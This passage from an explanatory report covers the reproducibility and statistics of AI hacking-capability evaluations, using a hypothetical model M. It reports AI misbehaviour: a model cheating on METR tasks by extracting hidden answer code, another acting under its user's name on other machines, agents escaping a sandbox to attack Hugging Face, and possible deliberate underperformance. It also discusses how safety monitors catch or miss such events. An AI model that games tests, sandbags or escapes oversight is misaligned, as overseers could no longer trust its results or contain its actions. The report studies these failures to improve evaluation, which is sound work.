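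The formula is too optimistic when runs are related. Suppose the 60 runs were ten attempts at each of six simulated networks. M might know the flaw in one network and succeed nearly every time there, while failing every attempt at another. A standard correction multiplies the standard error by √(1 + (*m* − 1)ρ), where *m* is the number of attempts per network and ρ is the correlation between attempts at the same network. With *m* = 10 and ρ = 0.5, the standard error grows from 6.5 to about 15 points. The company would have learned about as much from 11 runs on 11 different networks. (If it only wants to know how M does on these six networks, it doesn't need the correction.)

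E1 needs a different calculation, because with no successes the formula gives a standard error of zero, which would wrongly imply that M's true success rate is known exactly. The company can instead find the success rate at which 60 straight failures would have a 5 percent chance of occurring. Setting (1 − *p*)^60 equal to 0.05 gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/60), or about 4.9 percent. This is the 95 percent upper bound, and dividing 3 by the number of runs gives nearly the same answer. Getting the bound below 1 percent takes 299 runs without a success. Lowering it to less than one in ten million, the limit in the illustrative case by Buhl, Sett and colleagues, would take about 30 million.

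These bounds also assume independent runs. If M's attempts at the same network always ended the same way, ten attempts at each of six networks would count as only six runs, and the bound would be 39 percent.

Small samples also make it difficult to compare models. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, on a simulated network attack. The older checkpoint finished the attack in 3 of 10 runs and the newer one in 6 of 10. If the two were equally capable, 9 successes in 20 runs would split at least this unevenly about 37 percent of the time (Fisher's exact test, two-sided *p* ≈ 0.37).

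Chance alone would produce a gap this large more than a third of the time. The newer checkpoint may well be better, but these counts don't establish that it is, or that it is no more dangerous. If the true rates were 30 and 60 percent, UK AISI would need 40 to 50 runs of each checkpoint to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

### Rounding on the server

Even at temperature 0, a model can give different outputs for the same request, because computers keep a limited number of digits and the order of a sum can change the answer. In an example from Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, while subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A server processes several users' requests in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how it divides up its sums. The same request can therefore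 produce slightly different numbers at busy and quiet times. When two candidate tokens are nearly tied, that difference can change which one the model picks.

The lab asked a large Qwen model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The lab replaced the relevant low-level routines, or kernels, with batch-invariant ones, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. After that, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, the new kernels took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the developers of SGLang, a program for serving models, adopted the method.

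Like wording, rounding can affect scores. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four small models at temperature 0 under 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. With BF16, a common 16-bit number format, one model's accuracy on the 30 competition maths problems of AIME'24 had a standard deviation of 9.15 points across the combinations. With 32-bit numbers the deviation was zero, but memory use and running time doubled. AIME'24 exaggerates the effect because each problem is worth more than three points. On a larger maths set, the same model's deviation was about one point.

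The two groups disagree about the cause. Yuan and colleagues attribute it to the order in which parallel threads on the chip finish their work. Thinking Machines Lab quotes and rejects that explanation, noting that a chip repeating the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times gives exactly the same result each time. Its identical Feynman answers are good evidence that batch size was the cause on its own server. A second team with different chips would still need matching equipment or more precise arithmetic, because the lab's kernels can give different results on other hardware or software versions.

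Perfect repeatability can also make the statistics misleading. If M runs at temperature 0 on a fully deterministic server and simulator, 60 attempts at the same task will be identical and count as only one sample. The company should sample at a normal temperature and give each run its own recorded seed, the number from which the server generates its random draws. Each run is then repeatable, and the 60 runs still differ from one another.

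### Hardware and time limits

The score of an agent that writes and runs programs also depends on the machine it works on. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes an experiment with Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that agents carry out through a command line. Anthropic kept the model, harness and tasks fixed and varied only the computing resources. The score was 6 points higher with no resource limit than with the benchmark's recommended amounts strictly enforced.

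Increasing resources to about three times the recommended amounts mainly prevented crashes. Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8 to 2.1 percent of tasks, but the score barely changed because most of the crashed runs would have failed anyway. With more than that, agents could install large software libraries or run tests that need a lot of memory, and they solved tasks they had previously failed. On SWE-bench, which needs less memory, a fivefold increase added only 1.54 points.

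Anthropic recommends that each task have a guaranteed minimum of resources and a higher ceiling at which the system stops the run. Testers should set the two so that scores at the minimum and the ceiling differ by no more than noise. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench used this method to set time, processor and memory limits for version 4.0, and report fewer timeouts and errors than in version 3.0.

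For an inability argument, the company should give M at least as much memory and time as the engineers do. A run that stops because the machine ran out of memory is poor evidence that M couldn't have finished the attack, so the company should count such runs separately.

### The harness

In September 2026, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple games that come without instructions. The score depends on how many actions a player needs compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results on the benchmark's semi-private games with two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that OpenAI designed for its models. It preserves Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction, which replaces the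 earlier parts of a long conversation with a summary.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

ARC Prize published the two headline scores, 62.7 and 99.9 percent, together. They differ in reasoning effort as well as harness, so the gap between them isn't due to the harness alone. At equal effort, the gap is 36 points on the maximum setting and 45 on the high setting. The 99.9 percent result cost about $19,000, and the 62.7 percent result cost about $26,000.

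OpenAI had investigated the cause in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and switching on compaction raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 percent. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but Astra's score rose by more in ARC Prize's own tests.

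Both of Astra's scores are correct. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models on equal terms and the other harness to see what a model can do with its maker's tools. Comparing a score from one with a score from the other is a common error. The Next Web acknowledges in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that it had compared Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent, which came from the Standard harness. It should have used Astra's Standard score of 62.7 percent.

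Reproducing a score requires the original harness, so anyone quoting a score should name the harness used. A company arguing that a model *cannot* do something should also try the best harness it can find. Tested only on the Standard harness, Astra would have looked far less capable at these games than it was.

### The grader

A program that checks for a particular file gives the same verdict every time. Many agent tests are too complicated to grade this way, so they use another language model, whose output can also vary because of sampling and rounding.

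Even a small grader error rate matters when the expected score is zero. Suppose M never succeeds, but the grader mistakenly passes 2 percent of failed runs. The chance of scoring 0 out of 60 is 0.98^60, or about 30 percent, so most reruns would show at least one success. A grader that misses real successes is worse for safety, because its errors support the company's claim.

*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) measures a grader's reliability by its discrepancy rate, the share of tasks on which a person and a model disagree about whether the agent passed. People could see the verdicts of the two grading models while making their own, which may have made the models look more reliable than they were. A fairer check would have people grade a sample without seeing the models' verdicts.

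Asking the grader narrow questions also helps. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026) ask a grader whether an agent put any API keys (passwords for software services) in an email, instead of whether it disclosed anything sensitive. For E1, the company should have someone read the transcripts of every apparent success and a random sample of the failures.

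### The scoring rule

Two teams can agree on exactly what a model did and still report different scores. METR, an organisation that tests frontier models, estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time. It measures length by how long a skilled person would need. In June 2026, METR (2026) published three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol from the same set of runs:

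| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same type of harness. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, which is why the interval in the middle row is so wide.

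METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Running the same tasks again would not make the estimate robust, because it depends so heavily on a choice the testers have to make. METR also thinks the wording of prompts and task instructions can influence how often a model cheats. It relied partly on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores from OpenAI to conclude that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models.

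The right way to score cheating depends on the claim. Counting it as failure makes sense if the question is whether a model can do honest programming work, but that rule would be dangerous for E1. If M broke out of the simulator and took the secret file directly, the company could not reasonably cite that run as evidence that M is bad at breaking into computers. Testers should choose the rule before they see the results, keep the transcripts, and publish the score under each plausible alternative.

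### Changes to hosted models

Outside testers often reach a model only through its developer's servers, where it can change without notice. Results can also vary with server traffic, even if the developer changes nothing. Anthropic noticed that pass rates fluctuated with the time of day, probably because replies took longer when traffic was heavy, but it has not measured the size of the effect.

Anthropic suggests running the tests at several times and on several days. A developer can also reserve hardware for its own tests, which outsiders usually can't do. Outsiders can ask for access to a fixed checkpoint, as METR had with Sol. They can also send the same short set of prompts before and after the main test. A marked change in the answers would suggest that the model or server had changed, though they could miss a small change.

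### When two institutes run the same test

Government institutes have begun to compare their methods directly through what is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Seah and colleagues' report covers the network's third joint exercise, which had participants from eight countries and the European Commission. The participants wanted to align their approaches to testing agents, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led on cybersecurity. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cyber tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

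The group working on fraud and leaks drew on public test sets, some of which used a language model to imitate the agent's tools, so the same command could get different replies. The group removed this source of variation at the start by writing the tools by hand, which made them less flexible but consistent.

Baek and colleagues, from the Singaporean and Korean institutes, then examined what happens when two teams build their own software for the same test. The teams agreed on 12 office tasks, such as scheduling a meeting without revealing confidential notes, and shared three anonymous models, a grading model and the criteria. Each institute built its own harness and tools and set its own limits on run length. The experiment therefore falls between reproducing a result and replicating it. The table shows how many runs were completely correct and completely safe.

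| Tasks and model | Singapore's runs | Korea's runs |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore's six tasks, Model A | 10 of 60 | 9 of 60 |
| Singapore's six tasks, Model B | 35 of 60 | 21 of 60 |
| Singapore's six tasks, Model C | 14 of 60 | 16 of 60 |
| Korea's six tasks, Model A | 12 of 56 | 12 of 60 |
| Korea's six tasks, Model B | 20 of 55 | 19 of 60 |
| Korea's six tasks, Model C | 10 of 52 | 11 of 60 |

Five of the six comparisons are close. The exception is Model B on Singapore's tasks, with a gap of 23 points. Fisher's test gives a *p* of about 0.02 for that gap, but across six comparisons there is roughly a one-in-ten chance of at least one result that uneven by luck. Model B was fully safe in all 60 of Singapore's runs and 59 of Korea's, so nearly all of the gap comes from how often it did the job correctly.

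The totals for Korea's tasks are uneven because Singapore's scoring excluded 17 runs that reached its length limit, while Korea's excluded none. If Singapore had counted Model A's four excluded runs as failures, its pass rate would have fallen from 21.4 to 20.0 percent, matching Korea's.

### A test that others can rerun

A company that wants outsiders to be able to check E1 should prepare four things:

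1. **A pinned environment.** The manifest already fixes the files. The company should add the chip type, number format, server version, memory and time limits.
2. **Stored transcripts.** These should cover every run, including crashed and excluded ones, with the seed, start time, tool replies and grader's verdict for each.
3. **A rerun script.** One command should make the runs, grade them, and calculate the score and its interval. A second command should regrade the stored transcripts without running M.
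4. **A stated tolerance.** The company should write down, before anyone reruns the test, how large a difference counts as agreement.

The tolerance depends on what the second team is doing.

| What the second team does | What it should expect |
|---|---|
| Regrades stored transcripts with a fixed program | An identical score |
| Regrades them with a language model | Mostly the same verdicts, with a measured rate of disagreement |
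| Reruns M with the same seeds, hardware and software, batch-invariant kernels and deterministic tools | Identical transcripts |
| Reruns M on an ordinary server | Different transcripts, but a pass rate from the same distribution |
| Builds its own harness or simulator | Possibly a different pass rate, even if neither team made a mistake |

For a rerun on an ordinary server, the company can calculate the tolerance from the standard errors. If M's true pass rate is 50 percent, the difference between two sets of 60 runs has a standard error of √(0.25/60 + 0.25/60), or about 9 points, so two careful teams could report scores 15 points apart by chance.

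The outside team at the start of this section got 2 successes where the company had none. Fisher's test gives a *p* of about 0.50, so the two scores are statistically compatible, and by that standard the team reproduced the company's result. But if the transcripts confirm even one of those successes, the company can no longer rely on C0.

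## What must be written down, and what does the written record show?

The manifest for E1 lists the simulated network as `network-sim-3.tar`. A careful reader will wonder what happened to versions 1 and 2. A programmer may have just corrected a few spelling mistakes in them, or M may have broken into both networks and the testers then built a harder one. The hashes match either way, and an outside team could rerun the test many times on version 3 without learning which happened.

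Only the people who built the networks can answer that question, and by the time anyone asks they may have forgotten or left. The company therefore needs them to write down their decisions and reasons as they work.

### What code and logs leave out

The table lists five questions a reviewer might ask about E1 and compares the company's files with the notes its staff could have kept. The answers, like the rest of the example, are invented.

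| Question | What the files contain | What someone has to write down |
|---|---|---|
| Why this test? | The simulated network | "We copied the layout of our build servers, because M will work there. We left out the finance network." |
| What did the testers try and drop? | Old versions, if nobody deleted them | "M finished version 1 in 4 of 20 runs. We had left an administrator's password in a text file, so we removed it." |
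| Who decided? | The key that signed the manifest | "The head of security approved version 3. The product team wanted results by 15 September." |
| Who disagreed? | Nothing | "One tester objected that our real servers also have passwords in text files." |
| What remains doubtful? | Nothing | "No skilled person has tried version 3, so we don't know that anyone can finish it." |

These notes would change a reviewer's opinion of E1 more than another 60 runs would. If the tester is right about the real servers, version 1 was the more realistic network, and M's four successes on it are evidence against C0. The last note leaves open whether version 3 has any exploitable flaw. Both notes are defeaters for A2, the assumption that the simulation resembles real networks.

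Staff should write such notes before they know the results, since people easily find good reasons afterward for whatever they did. Git can help show the order of events, but anyone making a commit can set its date by hand. A timestamp from an outside service is stronger evidence.

A written reason, even a wrong or dishonest one, gives the reviewer a definite statement to check and a person to ask. OpenAI provided an example in July 2026, after pausing internal use of a model built to work alone for long periods. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that new safeguards caught considerably more of the model's misaligned actions, and that OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be of low severity. In one missed case, the model noticed that a resource had disappeared and began connecting to other machines under its user's name. It also tried and failed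 to connect to other employees' machines. A company worried about network attacks might not call that low severity. Readers can dispute the rating only because OpenAI also described the incident.

### Twenty tests, three reported

Suppose the company ran twenty different hacking tests on M, each with a threshold score that would alarm its security staff. The company's report describes three of the tests, and M scored below the threshold on all three. These results are genuine, and outsiders can reproduce them.

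Suppose that M is a capable hacker, with an 80 percent chance of reaching the alarming score on any one test, independently of the others. If the company had named three tests in advance, the chance of three reassuring results would have been 0.2³, or 0.8 percent. If it can choose after seeing all twenty, it needs only at least three reassuring results among them, which has a chance of about 79 percent. The same three scores are therefore strong evidence in the first case and almost worthless in the second, and a reader of the report can't tell which case applies.

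A plan fixed before testing would let the reader tell. It lists every test the company intends to run, with the number of runs, the alarming score, the rules for excluding a run, and the results that would make the company give up C0. The company hashes the plan and lodges the hash with an outsider before the first run. The hash does not reveal the plan, so this costs the company no secrecy. When the company later hands over the plan along with its results, it has to account for each of the twenty tests:

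| What happened | Number of tests |
|---|---|
| Finished, M below the alarming score | 3 |
| Finished, M at or above the alarming score | 11 |
| Abandoned because of software faults | 4 |
| Abandoned because of cost | 2 |

The company's "no alarms in three tests" turns out to be eleven alarms in fourteen.

Such a report can come about without anyone lying. A tester who sees an alarming score will naturally look for a fault in the test, and most tests have one. If the tester doesn't search the reassuring tests equally hard, the faults they find will mostly be in the alarming ones, and they can drop eleven tests while sincerely believing that each exclusion was justified.

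Medicine offers good evidence of how much a complete record matters. In a 2008 study, Turner and colleagues compared 74 antidepressant trials registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) with what had appeared in journals. The FDA considered 38 of the trials positive, and journals had published 37 of those. Of the other 36 trials, 22 were never published and 11 were published in a form that made them look successful. As a result, 94 percent of the published trials looked positive, while the FDA considered 51 percent of all 74 positive.

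The company could still cheat by submitting several plans and later producing only the most flattering one, so the outsider should count the hashes. It could also run the tests in secret before writing the plan, which a reviewer would discover only from the evaluation platform's full logs.

A strict plan also has a drawback, because good elicitation involves trying things that nobody thought of beforehand. For an inability argument, the company can simply let its testers improvise freely, provided it reports M's highest score from any method. Extra attempts can then only make M look more dangerous, so the company gains nothing by hiding how many it made.

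### Which document answers which question?

Developers publish several kinds of document about safety. A system card accompanies a model's release and describes its abilities, tests and safeguards. A risk report, such as the ones Anthropic's policy requires, covers a company's models over a period of months. An evaluation report describes one or more tests. METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, gave three time horizons for the model. The table shows what a reader could typically learn about M from each of these documents and from a safety case.

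| Document | What the reader could check | What would usually be missing |
|---|---|---|
| System card | That the company tested M's hacking ability, and the headline score | Why that score makes M safe enough for this use |
| Risk report | Which dangers the company considered, and how it weighed its safeguards | The details of individual runs |
| Evaluation report | The set-up, number of runs, scoring rule and uncertainty | What the company decided because of the result |
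| Safety case | Every step from E1 to C0, with the assumptions | The underlying evidence, unless the author attaches it |

These are tendencies, and a long system card can contain more argument than a short safety case. A company can call a document whatever it likes, so a reader should look for the missing items rather than trust the title.

A safety case can also be too long. Anthropic, introducing some sketches of safety cases, says that a full one would need detailed quantitative assessments and experimental designs and "could easily be hundreds of pages long". Few people will read such a document closely. *Lessons from External Review of a Frontier AI Safety Case* reports that six reviewers each spent roughly a day a week for three months reviewing a case from Google DeepMind. A developer who wants a case checked properly has to make the argument easy to follow as well as complete.

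### Standards for reporting, and how much companies disclose

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a standard for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. They wrote it after consulting experts in government, universities, civil society and AI companies. A developer following the standard reports how the test relates to a threat, how testers built and graded it, how they elicited the model's abilities, and how the model's scores compare with people's.

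STREAM also covers interpretation, which developers find easier to leave vague. The developer should state which results would have overturned its conclusion, whether it decided this in advance, how long its staff had to study the results, and whether any of them disagreed. Nearly all of this would apply to a hacking test. The company in the example could easily report its 60 runs and their settings, but it would have to admit that it has no human baseline for version 3 and that one of its testers objected.

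STREAM is a standard for reports, so a developer can fully meet it with a poor test, though a good report makes the test's weaknesses easier to see. Its narrow subject is a more practical limitation, because readers have no comparable checklist for tests of whether a model deceives its users or escapes its sandbox.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures disclosure more broadly. For the 2025 edition, Wan, Klyman and colleagues scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, covering how each company built its main model, the model itself, and what happens after release. A company earns a point for each item it discloses. Some companies submitted the information themselves, and the researchers searched public documents for the rest.

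The average score was 40 out of 100, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The researchers changed many indicators and added companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, which may explain part of the fall. The largest gaps were in information about training data, the computing used in training, and how people use the models and with what effects. Information about use matters a good deal for safety cases because, without it, an outsider can't tell whether people have gone beyond the stated use.

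A high score is not evidence of safety, because the index awards points for disclosure. A company could earn a point by publishing a terrible test result.

### OpenAI's guidelines for training runs

Companies usually write these documents for a release, but a model can do harm while still in training. OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* on 28 September 2026, soon after it paused work on its most capable models. It proposes that developers complete "structured safety documentation" before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI says that full safety cases remain an aspiration because each new level of capability brings behaviour nobody designed, which makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

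Bu Shuqing (卜淑情), in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes the procedure for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn:

1. The training team writes an argument that covers alignment training, the sandbox that contains the model, and live monitoring.
2. Another team member writes a dissent report, which looks for holes in the argument and gives a separate estimate of the risk. The training team has to reply.
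3. Senior leaders review the case, including the head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Any one of them can veto the run.
4. During training, the run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. If a new discovery undermines the safety case, OpenAI is to have a plan ready for pausing every affected run.

The guidelines also call for tamper-proof transcripts of training, evaluations and internal use. One method is write-once storage, which makes it harder for agents to hide what they did and prevents accidental edits, according to The Indian Express. This offers more protection than hashes like those in M's manifest, which would reveal that somebody had altered a transcript but could not restore the original.

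According to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (ITHome), OpenAI also wants to be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model, such as grading other models or generating their training data. If the company discovered that M was deceptive after using it as a grader for six months, it would need a record of those uses to know which other results to throw out.

The dissent report seems to me the best idea in the guidelines. Most organisations let staff object, but an objector has to volunteer and may annoy their colleagues. Under the guidelines, somebody has the job of objecting, and the training team can't ignore what they write. A later reader can also learn from the report which defeaters the company knew about when it went ahead.

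A dissent report is useful only if the dissenter feels free to be harsh, and former staff have questioned whether people at OpenAI do. In early October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Korbak, Balesni and Jasmine Wang; Wang had co-led its safety cases programme. In their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they say that the handling of their dismissal has made former colleagues afraid to speak. OpenAI replied that the three had broken its rules on sensitive information and that it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. Outsiders can't settle who is right, but if staff are afraid, for whatever reason, a mild dissent report is weak evidence that the safety case had no serious flaws.

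Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, welcomes the vetoes but would extend them to the board and technical staff, so that they aren't all held at one level of management. He also doubts that the whole list, even if fully carried out, would make an adequate safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He worries, among other things, that the guidelines work by listing risks.

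Outsiders will see only part of the resulting record. Bu reports that internal oversight bodies are to have access to the safety cases, and that auditors are to have enough access to verify them. The public is to receive the findings of investigations into serious incidents. By November, OpenAI had said it required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, or from internal use to release.

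### Replaying a known incident

Stored transcripts also let a developer test new safeguards on old events. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* outlines an expanded monitoring system that OpenAI described on 29 October. For frontier training runs, a reviewing model reads an agent's recent reasoning and actions. If it finds something suspicious, an investigating agent searches the wider transcripts, reconstructs events and can run code to check the evidence. The system alerts a person if the problem may need intervention.

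OpenAI then replayed its records of July's attack on Hugging Face through the new system. In the replay, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*.

That is a useful result, and OpenAI couldn't have obtained it without good records. If the new system had missed the attack, OpenAI would have learned that it was inadequate. Detecting the attack is much weaker evidence that the system is adequate, because OpenAI built it afterward, when its staff already knew what the agents had done and could design the system to catch it. The next group of agents may escape by another route or hide their reasoning better.

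A single replay also doesn't measure how often the monitor raises false alarms. A monitor that raised an alert every 30 minutes regardless of what the agents did would have passed this test, but its operators would soon have learned to ignore it. Because the agents in a recording can't react, the replay shows when the alert would have come but not what would have happened afterwards. That would have depended on how quickly somebody responded and what the agents did next.

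In its July test, OpenAI let the model act again in rebuilt versions of the environments where it had misbehaved. A model can react to the safeguards in such a test, but OpenAI notes that it may not repeat the misaligned action, because of randomness and imperfect reconstruction. The developer has to choose between a fixed recording of the incident and a live rerun in which the incident may not recur.

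A monitor's performance on events its designers haven't seen is better evidence. In September, a model in training exploited a fault in OpenAI's internet settings to reach the live internet. Business Today reports that monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. But this is one incident, and a list of flagged incidents would omit any that the monitor missed.

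Random checks are one way to find the misses. For some traffic, NDTV Profit explains, OpenAI uses a cheaper first filter and sends 5 percent of what passes for further review. If 14 dangerous episodes passed the filter, the chance that the sample included at least one would be 51 percent (1 − 0.95^14). A developer could also keep some past incidents secret from the people who build the monitor and have a separate team stage new ones.

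### What the law requires

Laws in Europe and the United States now require some of these documents. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices fit California's law and the European Union's code of practice. It covers models that OpenAI has released and some internal uses, where the risk comes from a model circumventing oversight. The rules differ in how closely a reader could check a test from the resulting record.

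The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, including test results, and to give it to the European Commission's AI Office on request. For models that pose systemic risk, roughly the most capable ones, Article 55 also requires providers to run evaluations using standardised, state-of-the-art protocols, document their adversarial testing and report serious incidents. The Commission can also run its own evaluations. The Act does not require a provider to show that anyone else has reproduced its results.

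The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply, is more specific. Its safety chapter requires rigorous evaluations, and it defines rigour as including internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means, roughly, that the result comes from the model and not from a flaw in the test. External validity is close to what this reference calls transfer, which is how far a test result holds where the system is used. Reproducibility means that others could obtain consistent results with the same inputs, code and conditions. A signatory can meet this requirement without anyone having reproduced its tests.

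Signatories also give the AI Office a report on each model that includes their reasons for considering the risk acceptable and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five samples would be a weak check on E1. If the grader had missed two successes among the 60 runs, five random transcripts would have about a 16 percent chance of including at least one of them.

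California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires a large frontier developer to publish a safety framework and, when it releases a new model, a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The developer must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use. These summaries could cover a model like M, since the law's definition of catastrophic risk includes major harm from a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. The law does not require an outside audit or a reproducible test.

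SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A developer that reports only three of its twenty tests might break that rule. But the law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, and the developer could argue that it honestly believed the other seventeen tests were faulty.

New York's legislature came closer to requiring reproducible tests. The version of the RAISE Act it passed in June 2025 would have made developers record their tests and results in enough detail for third parties to replicate the testing procedure ("reproduce" it, in this report's terms). Later amendments brought the Act, which takes effect in January 2027, much closer to California's and appear to have removed that requirement. Even the original wording covered only tests used to assess the model, so the company in the example could have argued that it didn't apply to `network-sim-1`,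 which M beat four times.

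## How much does a repeated result add to confidence in safety?

None of these laws requires anyone to reproduce a developer's tests, but suppose the company arranges it anyway. Two outside teams each use the code, data and settings behind E1 to put M through another 60 runs, and M fails every run. Management would naturally become more confident in C0, the claim that M cannot complete a network attack. How much more confident it should be depends on what could have been wrong with the original test, because rerunning a test reduces some kinds of error but not others.

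### Random and systematic error

Random error varies from run to run, for instance because the server draws different words, while systematic error shifts every run in the same direction. Suppose M completes an easier task in half of its attempts, but the grader misses one success in five. The expected score is then 40 percent, however many times anyone runs the test.

After 60 runs, the 95 percent interval around a score of 40 percent extends from about 28 to 52 percent, which includes the true figure of 50. After 6,000 runs, it extends from 39 to 41 percent, which excludes the true figure and leaves the company confident in a wrong number.

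In general, the expected squared error of a score is *B*² + σ²/*n*, where *B* is the systematic error, σ² is the variance of a single run and *n* is the number of runs. More runs shrink only the second term. Here *B* is 10 points, so the typical error (the square root of the total) falls from 11.8 points with 60 runs to 10.0 points with 6,000, and can't fall below 10.

A false assumption in the safety case usually acts as a systematic error. If A1 is false and the testers' prompts don't bring out M's real ability, they won't bring it out in the next 60 runs either.

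### What clean results do to the odds

Bayes' theorem shows how much this matters for C0. Call M "capable" if, at its full ability, it would complete the attack in at least 5 percent or so of its attempts. A campaign is one full set of 60 runs, and it is clean if M never succeeds. Three numbers describe what the company believes before testing:

- *p* is the chance that M is capable.
- *a* is the chance that A1 holds, meaning that the testers' methods bring out M's full ability. It doesn't depend on whether M is capable.
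- *b* is the chance that a capable model gets through one campaign without a success, purely by luck, when A1 holds.

After *n* clean campaigns that all use the same methods, there are three possibilities. M may be capable and A1 true, in which case M was lucky *n* times, and the probability of all this is *p* × *a* × *bⁿ*. M may be capable and A1 false. Every campaign then looks clean, so the probability is *p* × (1 − *a*). Or M may be incapable, in which case every campaign is also clean, with probability 1 − *p*. Dividing the cases in which M is capable by the total gives

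P(capable after *n* clean campaigns) = *p*(*abⁿ* + 1 − *a*) / [*p*(*abⁿ* + 1 − *a*) + 1 − *p*].

Suppose *p* is 0.3 and *b* is 0.05. This value of *b* corresponds to the 4.9 percent upper bound on M's success rate from E1, so it suits a model that only just counts as capable. The table gives the chance that M is capable for three degrees of trust in A1.

| Clean campaigns | A1 certain | A1 95% likely | A1 80% likely |
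|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| One | 2.1% | 4.0% | 9.3% |
| Two | 0.1% | 2.2% | 8.0% |
| Three | 0.005% | 2.1% | 7.9% |
| Any number | Approaches 0 | Never below 2.1% | Never below 7.9% |

If A1 is certain, each new campaign cuts the remaining risk to about a twentieth. If A1 is only 80 percent likely, the first campaign is very informative, the second removes little more than one percentage point of risk, and later ones remove almost none. A company that has run one campaign and has money for more work should therefore spend it on strengthening A1. Raising *a* from 0.8 to 0.95, for instance through more thorough elicitation, lowers the risk to 4.0 percent, which is lower than any number of repeats could bring it with *a* still at 0.8.

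These figures depend on invented inputs, and the calculation makes the deliberately pessimistic assumption that a capable M never succeeds when A1 fails. With mediocre elicitation, M might still succeed occasionally. If a capable M had a 20 percent chance of being caught in each campaign even when A1 fails, ten clean campaigns would reduce the risk to about 0.9 percent. Enough repetition can therefore make up for a weak test, but it doesn't help if the testers left out a tool that the attack requires or if M fails on purpose every time.

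Clean results should also lower the company's trust in A1. In the 80 percent column, the chance that A1 is false rises from 20 to 26 percent after one clean campaign. This is because a clean result is certain if A1 is false, but if A1 is true, the campaign would have had a good chance of exposing a capable M.

In other settings, this effect can be strong enough that more agreement reduces confidence. In *Too good to be true*, Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) consider a police line-up in which a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52 percent of the time and an innocent one 13 percent of the time. They also assume a small chance that the police ran the line-up badly, making every witness 90 percent likely to pick the suspect, guilty or not. If that chance is 1 percent, and guilt and innocence were equally likely beforehand, no number of unanimous witnesses can make guilt 95 percent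 certain. Even if the chance is one in ten thousand, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence of guilt than three. Honest witnesses make mistakes, so a long run of unanimous identifications suggests that something is wrong with the line-up.

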